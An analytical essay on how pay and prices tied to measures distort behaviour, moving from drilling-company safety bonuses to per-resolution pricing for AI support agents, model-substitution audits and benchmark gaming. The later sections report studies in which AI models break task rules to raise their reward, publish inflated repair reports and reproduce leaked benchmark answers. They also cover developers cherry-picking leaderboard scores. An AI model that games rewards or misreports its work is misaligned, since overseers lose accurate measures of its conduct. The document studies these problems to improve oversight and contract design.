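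The blowout had little effect on these measures. Suppose a drilling company's employees work 40 million hours in a year. A recordable rate of 0.74 would then mean 148 cases. Nine of those are deaths, without which the rate would have been 0.70. A severity rate of 35.4 would mean 7,080 points. If each death scores 30, the nine deaths add 270 points, or about 4% of the total. If the company scores the blowout as a single incident, it adds 30 points, or less than 0.5%. The scale's highest score was for a single death, so an explosion that killed 11 people and badly damaged a coastline could add no more points than a falling tool that might have killed someone.

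Transocean's directors could override the formula. After deaths in 2008 they paid nothing for safety, and after deaths in four regions in 2009 they paid top executives no cash bonus. For 2010 they cancelled only the half of the safety payment that depended on the recordable rate, and the executives received 44.8% of their target bonuses. By the company's weights, about 17 of those percentage points came from safety, 28 from installing a new software system, and none from the financial measures.

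Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) reported that the chief executive's cash bonus was $374,062 and that safety accounted for a quarter of the bonuses. Safety was a quarter of the target but, on these figures, about 38% of what the company paid. After a public outcry, the executives gave $250,000 in safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, a decision SkyTruth welcomed in *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011). The SEC's staff kept asking Transocean for better disclosure. In a later exchange, they pointed out that the company had told them how the rig's severity rate compared with those of its roughly 130 other rigs, but had left the comparison out of the text it proposed to publish.

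The letter shows that a safety formula can pay more than its target in a year when the company loses a rig and nine employees, but not that the bonuses influenced any decision on the Deepwater Horizon. The directors set the targets in February, before the blowout, and settled the 2010 payments after it. The letter does not describe how the crew or their managers responded to the targets. Critics who saw the awards as proof that Transocean paid people to neglect the well inferred this from the pay alone.

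### Twenty clean years

Disasters are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of safety, so a buyer who paid for it instead of for low injury counts could easily reward a dangerous plant. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year has a 98% chance of going 20 years without one (0.999^20), and a plant ten times as dangerous has an 82% chance. If an inspector initially thinks a plant is equally likely to be either kind, 20 disaster-free years should make her only about 55% confident that it is the safer kind. She would need about 250 disaster-free years to consider the safer kind ten times as likely as the other.

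Paying managers for years without a disaster also gives them very little incentive to prevent one. Suppose a plant's owner promises its managers $1 million for each such year. Cutting the annual risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.1% raises their expected bonus by $9,000 a year. They will not spend $5 million of their budget on new valves for that if the rest of their bonus depends on the same budget.

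The owner has more at stake. If a disaster costs $1.5 billion, as at Texas City, the same improvement saves the owner an average of $13.5 million a year. But a manager who expects to move on in two years will probably be gone before any disaster happens. The Baker Panel found high turnover among BP's refinery managers and warned that time without an accident can make people complacent. The same arithmetic applies to rare catastrophic harm from AI systems.

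An industry can learn more from its combined record. Over 20 years, a hundred of the safer plants would have two disasters in total on average, and a hundred of the more dangerous ones would have about 20. A regulator could tell from those totals which group was safer, but not which individual plants deserved a bonus.

### Chance and concealment

Ordinary injuries are much more common than disasters, but still too rare to be a reliable measure of safety at most firms. In the first version of their study, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) used 17 years of data covering trillions of hours of work. They concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random, and found no discernible association between the recordable rate and deaths. They advise against quoting the rate to several decimal places, and consider comparisons of companies, projects or teams by this rate statistically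 invalid in nearly every practical case.

"Random" here means that luck accounts for most of the differences between firms' recorded rates, not that precautions are useless. A contractor with 500 workers and a true rate of 1.0 would expect five recordable injuries a year. If injuries occur independently, it will have two or fewer in about one year in eight, and eight or more about as often. Transocean's scale paid double for a 20% improvement on the target and nothing for a deterioration of more than 20%. On a similar scale with a target of 1.0, the contractor would earn double in 44% of years and nothing in 24%, with no change in safety.

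The rate is also a poor way to choose contractors. If two such firms have true rates of 0.8 and 1.2, a client that rejects any bidder whose rate for the past year was above 1.0 will reject the safer firm about one time in five and accept the more dangerous firm almost half the time.

Injury rates are less noisy at larger firms, but often still too noisy. In the example with 40 million hours, the gap between Transocean's target of 0.73 and its result of 0.74 is two injuries out of about 150, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 12. Under Holmström's formula, a measure this noisy would get a weak incentive even if it reflected what the buyer wanted, and the lack of any visible link between injury rates and deaths suggests that it does not.

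Injury bonuses also give workers a reason to hide injuries. Suppose each member of a crew of 50 receives $500 if the whole crew goes a month without a recordable injury. A man who reports a sprained wrist costs his colleagues a total of $24,500. A supervisor can also influence what counts, because a cut closed with stitches is recordable while one closed with adhesive strips is first aid. Such gaming is hard to detect because the only witnesses may share the bonus. It could also weaken any statistical link between reported injuries and deaths, because a firm can hide a sprain much more easily than a death.

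The evidence from BP suggests only indirectly that bonuses led to under-reporting of injuries. The refinery's managers wrote in their 2005 plan that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". The Baker Panel thought that BP's system probably led to under-reporting of process incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). But the workers said they feared blame and punishment, and neither inquiry measured how many injuries went unreported because of a bonus.

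Defenders of injury rates can point to real gains. The Baker Panel credited BP with a significant improvement in personal safety and a relatively effective system for managing it. At a refinery with 2,000 workers, cutting the rate from 1.5 to 0.7 prevents 16 recordable injuries a year. Cutting the yearly chance of an explosion like the one at Texas City from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 prevents, on average, about 1.6 injuries a year and one death every seven years. Preventing explosions matters more for reducing deaths and financial losses, but ordinary accidents cause most workplace injuries.

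A company therefore has good reason to keep trying to reduce injuries. Doing so does not weaken process safety if the two kinds of work do not compete for money and attention, and if nobody takes a low injury rate to mean that the equipment is sound. At BP, people did take a low injury rate to mean that, and the two kinds of work probably did compete.

### Leaks, overdue repairs and near misses

The usual proposal is to measure process safety directly. Companies can use leading indicators, which measure whether preventive work has been done, such as inspecting equipment by the due date and completing action items. They can also count small failures, including leaks and near misses. Before Texas City, British regulators had told BP that it needed specific process safety indicators because injury rates are not a reliable guide to the risk of a major accident. They reached this conclusion after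 several accidents in 2000 at the company's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland.

These measures gave plenty of warning at Texas City. Incidents in which material escaped from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Chance would almost never produce a rise that large if leaks occurred independently at a constant rate, though leaks can come in clusters and better reporting can raise the count. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the action items from its process safety investigations.

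There were more specific warnings at the unit that exploded, where earlier near misses had closely resembled the accident. In more than three-quarters of the unit's startups over the previous five years, liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the level gauge. The same vent system had also released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, three of which were not in any BP database.

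The case is good evidence that leaks and overdue repairs can reveal a dangerous plant, but weak evidence that they predict disasters in general. Investigators looked for warning signs after an explosion, when they already knew where to look. To test how well these signs predict disasters, researchers would have to follow many refineries and count how often leaks and overdue repairs rose without a later explosion. The rarity of disasters, which makes a clean record uninformative, also makes this hard. Even a hundred plants, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, would have only one disaster every ten years on average. A better argument for counting leaks is that refinery fires usually start with an escape of flammable material, so fewer leaks mean fewer chances for a fire to start.

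Paying for these indicators would also create problems. A plant could earn a bonus for fewer near misses by not reporting them, or a bonus for more reports by filling in forms about trivial ones. Texas City's programme for watching workers' behaviour produced 48,000 safety observations in 2004 but typically did not cover process safety. The number of overdue inspections would be harder to fake if an outside verifier tested randomly chosen valves, which would also check how good the inspections were.

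Researchers are still looking for a replacement for the recordable rate. In the American Society of Safety Professionals podcast *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), Elif Erkal of the Construction Safety Research Alliance recommends assessing whether a site has controlled its high-energy hazards, such as heavy loads hanging over workers. She would include this assessment in a balanced scorecard rather than rely on a single number for safety. Managers can use it to find a missing control before anyone gets hurt.

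## AI support agents priced per resolved conversation

The seller of Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions by chat and email, charges companies $0.99 per resolved conversation, including when a customer reads an answer and leaves without replying. The answer may have solved the problem, or the customer may have given up, but the charge is the same.

### From seats to results

Software companies long charged per seat, a fixed fee for each employee who used the program. Under this pricing, an AI agent that works well can reduce the seller's revenue. If the agent answers so many questions that a support department with 50 licences needs only 30 employees, the seller loses 40% of its revenue from that department. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) describes sellers moving from subscriptions to charges based on use and on results.

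AI developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, so the buyer pays as much for a wrong answer as for a right one of the same length. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, add that paying per token rewards wordy answers, while a flat subscription rewards a provider for spending less on each answer. They favour outcome-based payment and cite Amazon guidance that suggests paying an AI recruitment agent one sum for each candidate it screens successfully and another for each hire.

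Fin began as a product of Intercom, a helpdesk software company. In May 2026 Intercom renamed itself Fin and kept the old name for the helpdesk. Salesforce agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026), and announced on 10 September that the purchase was complete (Salesforce, 2026).

### What counts as a resolution

*Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page by Sher, lists these prices for chat and email on Intercom's own helpdesk. The list predates the closing of the sale to Salesforce.

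| Outcome | What has to happen | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The customer asks for no more help after Fin's last answer | $0.99 |
| Procedure handoff | Fin completes a procedure that the buyer set up to end in a transfer to staff or to another automated process | $0.99 |
| Disqualification | A sales prospect fails the buyer's criteria | $0.99 |
| Qualification | A sales prospect meets the criteria, and Fin routes them accordingly | $9.99 |

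According to Fin's pricing page, buyers who run Fin on another company's helpdesk pay $49 a month, which covers 50 resolutions, and $0.99 for each further outcome.

A resolution can be confirmed or assumed. The customer confirms it by replying with something like "Ok thanks". If the customer leaves after an answer without asking for anything else, the seller assumes that the answer worked. On other companies' helpdesks, the seller assumes this after the customer has been silent for 24 hours.

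Several terms protect the buyer. The seller charges at most once per conversation, and charges nothing for a greeting or when the customer doesn't answer a clarifying question. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, the seller removes the charge, even in a later billing period. The seller also charges nothing when the software detects frustration and therefore transfers the customer to staff. But Sher confirms that the buyer pays $0.99 when a frustrated customer simply leaves.

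Sher also promises that buyers pay nothing when a customer explicitly asks for a human, but describes an exception elsewhere on the page. Some buyers set Fin to collect information before it transfers a customer. If the customer asks for a human and then stops replying without giving that information, the conversation counts as resolved and the buyer pays.

A procedure handoff can be useful even though a person finishes the job. Fin might collect an order number and a photograph of a broken lamp before it passes the customer to the refunds team. However, the same transfer costs $0.99 if the buyer wrote the instruction into a procedure, but is free if it was written as a general escalation rule. Buyers of the sales version also need to write their criteria carefully, because the seller's software decides whether each prospect qualifies, and the seller earns ten times as much when one does.

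The company that supplies the answers therefore also counts the resolutions. Buyers can open every conversation they paid for, but reading them all would take up much of the labour the software saves. Salesforce claims an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin. That figure presumably includes some customers who gave up, since the company's definition of a resolution includes conversations that customers leave without saying anything more. ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports the claim alongside a survey in which more than two-thirds of customers lacked confidence in how businesses use generative AI to deal with them. The survey was not specifically about Fin.

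### Complaints about assumed resolutions

In a post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a buyer, bosbeest (2025), complained about paying for wrong answers. The buyer's company makes photography equipment for theme parks and museums, where a broken machine soon leaves annoyed visitors queuing. When staff saw Fin give a useless answer, they stepped in at once. Because the customer had not yet asked for a person, Intercom counted a resolution and charged for it. During a server failure, staff wrote to everyone affected, and bosbeest says each reply cost about $1.

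The rule also gave staff a reason to hold back, because they could avoid the charge by letting the customer try the wrong steps, get frustrated and ask for a human.

According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule to stop buyers from cheating. Without it, a buyer could avoid every charge by sending in an employee after each good answer, before the customer had time to confirm it. Another user suggested that Intercom let buyers' staff cancel charges, and that Intercom investigate accounts that did so unusually often. Honest buyers could then help their customers promptly, and Intercom could still catch cheaters.

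At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that a reply from staff after Fin's answer would cancel the charge. A week later, bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, thanked the company for the change. An employee replied that the company had described its billing incorrectly, and that the charge applied unless the customer asked for more help, even if staff had stepped in. bosbeest answered that the announcement had appeared on a large slide next to the chief product officer, and the employee apologised.

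In the same thread, bosbeest reported that Fin had taken part in 40 conversations over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved, but had not solved nine of those. On that count, it solved seven of the 40, or 17.5%, not the 40% in Intercom's statistics. (The post gives 12.5%, which seems to be a slip.)

These accounts come from one buyer and a small number of conversations about equipment that is hard to support remotely. Other buyers on the forum had similar complaints, but some were pleased with Fin. One reported that confirmed resolutions rose from 15% to almost 30% after Fin began using the firm's past conversations.

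### A worked bill

Suppose an online retailer has 1,000 support conversations in a month. In 300 of them, the customer confirms that the problem is resolved, and in another 300, the customer leaves without replying to Fin's answer. The other 400 go to staff, none through a procedure handoff. The first two groups count as resolved, so the retailer pays $594 for 600 resolutions at $0.99 each. If 100 of the customers who didn't reply still had their problem, Fin solved only 500 problems, at about $1.19 each.

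That is still cheap if a conversation with staff costs $6. The retailer has overpaid by only $99, but 100 customers still have their problems, and nobody follows up because the retailer has recorded their conversations as resolved. If ten of them cancel subscriptions worth $300 a year each, the retailer loses $3,000 a year.

The retailer could ask to pay only for confirmed resolutions. The seller would then have to charge $1.98 for each to earn the same amount, and would have a reason to pester customers for a thank-you. A better method is to survey a random sample of silent customers. If a third of 100 respondents say their problem remains, the retailer pays for only two-thirds of the silent exits, and its bill falls to $495. Sampling error would typically change that bill by less than $30 either way. The British employment department used the same method for its job payments. The main weakness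 is that people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

The seller could also raise its income by making staff harder to reach. Suppose it hides the option to speak to a person, and 80 of the 400 customers who would have reached staff give up after an unhelpful answer:

| | Staff easy to reach | Staff hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolutions | 300 | 300 |
| Silent exits | 300 | 380 |
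| Conversations passed to staff | 400 | 320 |
| Bill | $594 | $673.20 |
| Reported resolution rate | 60% | 68% |
| Problems Fin really solved | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of each real solution | $1.19 | $1.35 |

The seller earns $79.20 more a month without solving any more problems. The retailer may not object, because it spends $480 less on staff and the reported resolution rate has gone up. The 80 customers are worse off, but they are not parties to the contract.

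The seller holds back mainly because it needs buyers to renew. In the example, hiding the staff raises revenue by 13%. If one buyer in ten normally cancels each year, the average buyer stays for ten years, and the seller loses the extra revenue if the cancellation rate rises above about 11.3%. A seller that expects buyers to notice therefore has little to gain. Buyers can notice by surveying customers or reading a sample of silent exits, and they can switch to competing agents. They can also write their own escalation rules for Fin. These restraints are weak when a buyer looks only at the resolution rate and the staff budget.

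The example shows only that the incentive exists. The forum complaints do not document any seller acting on it, and the research on AI contracts discussed below does not test for this. The closest report is from bosbeest, who learned from Intercom's support team in May 2025 that the company was phasing out the "That helped" and "Talk to Human" buttons. Customers can still type a request for a person, and the terms treat any follow-up question as a request for more help.

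### Who gets credit for the result

The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI has also begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support interactions. PYMNTS notes that the report relies on one source familiar with the matter.

PYMNTS also relays that Salesforce negotiates contracts whose price depends on how much its AI agents increase a client's sales or cut its costs. Such contracts come closer to what the buyer wants than a count of conversations does, but they can lead to disputes over how much of the change the software caused. The payments company Stripe has warned sellers that a rise in sales might come from a marketing campaign or the season, and that customers could dispute the cause unless the contract has explicit rules.

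Suppose a retailer spends $100,000 a month on support and agrees to pay the seller 20% of any saving. Costs fall to $75,000, so the seller claims $5,000. But the retailer has also repaired a fault in its checkout page that used to generate $10,000 of support work a month. The retailer therefore calculates that the software saved $15,000 and that the fee should be $3,000. Both sides agree on what the retailer spent, but they disagree about the baseline, which is what it would have spent without the software.

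The retailer could settle the dispute by sending a random tenth of conversations straight to staff and comparing the costs. A comparison group is easier to justify here than in a job placement programme, because the customers in it still get help. Paying per resolution avoids part of the dispute because each charge is tied to one conversation, although some customers would have found the answer on a help page anyway. The supplier also earns the same for easy questions as for hard ones, which gives it a reason to favour the easy ones.

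A seller that shares in the value of its work also has a reason to hold back doubtful work. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models a firm that gives its AI provider and its employees a share of the value of work that passes inspection. In the model, wrong deliveries fall from 61.3 to 2.9 and correct ones from 38.3 to 19.4, compared with token billing for the same way of using AI. The firm still moves from a large loss to a small profit. The result depends on the accuracy of the inspection, which the researchers assumed and did not measure.

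### Cheaper models behind the same name

A buyer who pays per token for a named AI model usually cannot see which model produced the answer, because the provider runs the model on its own computers and returns only text. The provider can therefore send some requests to a cheaper model and charge the full price, and the buyer may attribute a poor answer to chance.

Paying per resolution gives the seller a reason to care about quality, but it may be too weak. Suppose a strong model costs the seller $0.20 per conversation and resolves 60% of them, while a cheap one costs $0.05 and resolves 50%. At $0.99 per resolution, the seller makes $394 on 1,000 conversations with the strong model and $445 with the cheap one, so it gains $51 by switching. The buyer saves $99 in fees but pays staff $600 to handle another 100 conversations at $6 each, which leaves it $501 worse off.

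Some resellers appear to mislabel the models they sell. *KBF* (2026) cites measurement studies that found deceptive claims about models among unofficial resellers. It also presents a test for suspect services. The tester sends questions chosen to distinguish the advertised model from cheaper ones, then compares the replies with those of the official service. The test detected all 155 substitutions the researchers tried and produced no false positives in 16 comparisons without a substitution.

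Swapped models are harder to detect when a provider uses a different model for only some answers, or when honest providers run the same model in different ways. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that the hidden instructions a provider adds to each request can cause text-based tests to wrongly indicate a swap. Its method instead compares which software tools a model chooses to use. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports more success with text-based tests. Its audit estimated the share of answers that came from another model. The estimate was 4% when a provider had changed only the setting that controls how random the wording is, and 53% when the provider had replaced the model completely. The 53% estimate is far too low, but it is easy to tell apart from 4%.

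*API-TAIL* (2026) tested the harder case of a provider that swaps one answer in ten. Its test detected the swaps at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. These are good results, but a buyer could not safely withhold payment based on one such test. If ten of 100 providers cheat, the test would catch about seven, and at the worst false-alarm rate it would also flag about six of the 90 honest ones.

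### Contracts that pay on a quality test

A buyer can set the payment so that the better model is more profitable for the provider, instead of trying to prove which model the provider used. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) worked out how in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. An automated evaluator scores each answer, for example by running generated code against a set of tests, and the payment depends on the score.

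In the simplest case an answer passes or fails. Let the better model pass with probability p and the cheaper one with probability q, and let c be the difference in cost per answer. Using the better model raises the provider's expected pay by p − q times the payment for a pass, so that payment must be at least

c / (p − q)

For the support agent above, the required payment is $0.15/(0.6 − 0.5), or $1.50, so $0.99 was too little. If the test also passes many of the cheap model's bad answers, raising that model's pass rate to 58%, the payment has to rise to $7.50. Counting a customer's silence as success can raise the cheap model's pass rate in this way.

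When an answer can receive more than two scores, the buyer uses the statistical test that best separates the better model's scores from the cheap model's, and pays a fixed sum for each answer that passes. If R is the sum of the test's two error rates, the lowest payment that makes the vendor willing to use the better model is c/(1 − R). In the pass-or-fail example, the cheap model wrongly passes 50% of the time and the better one wrongly fails 40% of the time, so R is 0.9 and the payment is again $1.50.

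Saig and colleagues applied this to three sizes of Meta's older Llama models. The contract for an easy set of programming problems cost more than the contract for a hard set, because the models' pass rates were closer together on the easy set. The buyer does not need to know the provider's exact costs, only an upper limit on the cost difference between models. In the experiments, not knowing the exact costs raised the expected payment by about 15%.

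The theory assumes that buyer and provider both know how often each model earns each score. It also lets the provider choose only which model to use, so the provider cannot gain by tailoring answers to the evaluator. In one experiment the evaluator was GPT-4, and a real provider could study which answers such a model scores highly. The researchers acknowledge that benchmark questions are much less varied than real requests.

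Good evaluation costs money, so *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts that let the buyer start with a cheap check and pay for a better one only when it is worthwhile. In one experiment, the cheap check was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the costly one was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for a long answer without the comparison. Short answers went to the comparison, and the buyer paid $0.47 for each that won. If an answer that beats GPT-4 Turbo's is worth $2, the buyer gained 14% more than under the best contract with no choice about when to use the costly check.

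The adaptive contract needs more information than the statistical one, because the buyer has to know how each model performs on both checks. It is easy to compute when there are few models, or when the results of the two checks are independent for each model. Independence is plausible for randomly chosen software tests but not for two judges that tend to miss the same errors. As before, the provider can only choose a model, whereas a real provider might also pad its answers past 250 characters to avoid inspection.

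Inspection can also cost more than it is worth. Suppose good work is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the provider $1, and the cheap check reveals nothing. If the costly check also costs $1, the buyer gains nothing after paying for the work and the check. Checking at random would reduce the expense, and in theory the buyer could inspect very rarely and promise an enormous payment when it does. No real buyer could afford that promise, so the researchers also study contracts in which an inspection can only lower the payment.

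Both papers treat the length of the deal as fixed, but buyers of AI services can often leave at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that this can make an otherwise effective contract fail. If a provider is paid only when every task succeeds, and the buyer leaves after the first failure, the provider is never paid and has no reason to use anything better than the cheapest model.

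Paying per success can also fail if the buyer stops once a task is done, because the provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses. In coding data the researchers cite, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time at 8.05. One success therefore costs an average of 44.3 with Opus and 16.1 with Sonnet, so the provider prefers the weaker model however large the payment is. Fin charges at most once per conversation, which has a similar effect, since the seller earns $0.99 whether the first answer works or the fourth. A seller using a weak model would normally lose the payment when an impatient customer left, but Fin counts leaving after an answer as a resolution.

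Velasevic and colleagues propose that, whenever the buyer leaves, the provider gets a fixed sum if its record is at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheaper one. With those success rates, a provider with three successes and two failures gets paid, and one with two successes and two failures does not. A more lenient threshold protects honest providers from bad luck but requires a larger payment.

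This contract requires a quality score at every step and, in its basic form, known success rates for both models. A second version replaces those rates with a minimum quality that the provider promises, but the buyer still needs a score it can trust. The buyer also needs enough bargaining power to set the terms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few AI companies come to dominate the market, only large customers will be able to negotiate outcome-based prices. OpenAI's reported offer went to some of its major customers.

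## AI models chosen and rewarded by test scores

The contracts that Saig and colleagues designed for AI services let a provider choose only among existing models. A company that develops a model can also train it with a particular test in mind, try several versions and publish the best result. It has good reason to do so, because customers and investors compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule.

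### Payments to developers and rewards to models

Customer contracts seldom pay AI developers per point on a test. A high score earns money indirectly, through sales, investment and press coverage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks heavily influence research directions and funding decisions. That is plausible, but it is hard to estimate how strong the incentive is when it isn't written into a contract.

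Developers also use scores inside the company to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer gives each attempt a numerical reward and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers like rewards that a program can calculate, for example by checking whether a piece of software passes its tests, because they are cheap. The developer is now the buyer, the model is the supplier, and the reward, which takes the place of payment, depends on an indicator.

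Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the rewards given to AI systems with contracts and argued that both almost always leave out something the buyer wants. In one example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system collected points by circling the targets without finishing the race. They also applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to a self-driving car. A developer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but cannot easily reward it for making room for other drivers. The developer may do better to weaken the reward for speed, so that a much less reliable reward for considerate driving still has some effect.

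Developers usually apply test-score rewards to models that have already learned from human writing and instructions. These models follow rules and do honest work some of the time without a specific reward. Further training can displace that behaviour, much as the bonus displaced careful work in the Chinese factories. The comparison with human suppliers does not hold for a completely untrained system, which has no such behaviour to displace.

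In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks with explicit rules. Shen designed each task so that the model could complete it within the rules but could earn a higher reward by breaking them than by any permitted method. In one task, the model had to repair software and publish a report on the repair, and its reward depended on the report. It broke the rules in one of 48 attempts before training and in all 48 afterwards. The reported scores rose almost to the maximum while the repairs got worse. Even in a version with looser rules, the measured quality of the repairs fell from 0.93 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

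In another task the reward measured real output accurately, and training still increased rule-breaking. The model completed jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service, and the instructions limited how many it could send. Shen compared the original model with one trained only on output and one trained with a penalty for breaking a rule:

| | Before training | Rewarded for output | Output reward with a penalty |
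|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a rule, low limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Output, low limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Output, high limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A developer who looked only at output would have called the second model a success. The model had also become better at the work, since its output rose even when the limit was so high that the model had no need to exceed it. With the penalty, the model kept most of that gain and broke far fewer rules.

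In theory, the penalty has to exceed the difference between the best reward for breaking the rules and the best reward for following them. In one of Shen's tasks, the best permitted result scored 0.87 and a known violation scored 0.91, so a penalty above 0.04 makes that violation unprofitable. Shen used a penalty of 1. The penalty could work only because the software recorded every violation, which made compliance contractible. It also had only a weak effect on a model that had already learned to break the rules. After training on output alone, a model trained further with the penalty broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for one trained further without it.

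Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the model eventually broke the rules for a higher reward in 47 of 48 test attempts. The comparison of the same model before and after training is good evidence that the rewards changed its behaviour. But this was one small model on tasks designed to reward violations, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often commercial models break rules.

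### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 50 about 57%.

Singh and colleagues examined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had tested several unreleased variants of a model at once and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard.

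Choosing the highest of several scores raises the result even if the variants are identical. Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of one model, and luck typically moves each score by about 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the model's true score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the leaderboard. Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

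LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from this kind of error. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. The best of 50 draws is typically 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 11 points implies that luck moves each score by about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes.

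Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. The summary gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the body of the paper gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that these gains depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require about 27. In the researchers' only live test of different variants, two versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, but one pair is too little evidence to choose between these standard deviations.

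If the variants really differ, some of the gain will last, because the developer keeps the one that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is true for buyers who want what Arena's voters want, but buyers with other needs may get a model tuned to the wrong audience. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that human voters would respond the same way.

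Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. It still lets developers test several variants in private, but it marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules address scores that are high by chance and developers who submit one model and release another, but they don't stop developers from tuning a model to please Arena's voters.

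### Coding tests with faulty or leaked answers

Voters disagree about what makes a good answer, whereas a coding test seems to have an objective result. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier set and removed those with obvious defects. Three engineers checked each problem.

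The review missed many defective problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138. Most often, the tests required details that the description left out. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair failed if the model chose another name. Other tests also checked for repairs to different faults.

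The 138 problems were unusually hard, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of the full 500. A model that solved only sound problems would score at most about 84%. By February 2026 the leading score was 80.9%.

Models had also seen some of the answers. The problems came from public projects, whose code AI developers often use for training. OpenAI questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's wording. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but that was introduced in a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the set. For comparison, the leading score had risen by 6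 percentage points over the previous six months.

Faulty tests make leaked answers more valuable. If a test requires an arbitrary function name that the problem doesn't state, a good programmer cannot guess it, but a model that has seen the original fix may remember it. Once models solve most of the problems with sound tests, most of the points still available can be gained only by remembering answers, so a developer who keeps training for a higher score is increasingly training for memory.

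OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a review by five engineers per task found 249, or 34.1%. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

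Some of the defects raise scores. The engineers judged that the main defect in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Most of the other defects made correct repairs fail, and these affected about 25% of the benchmark. If models could not pass any of those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, whether by a lucky guess, by remembering the answer or by finding it somewhere.

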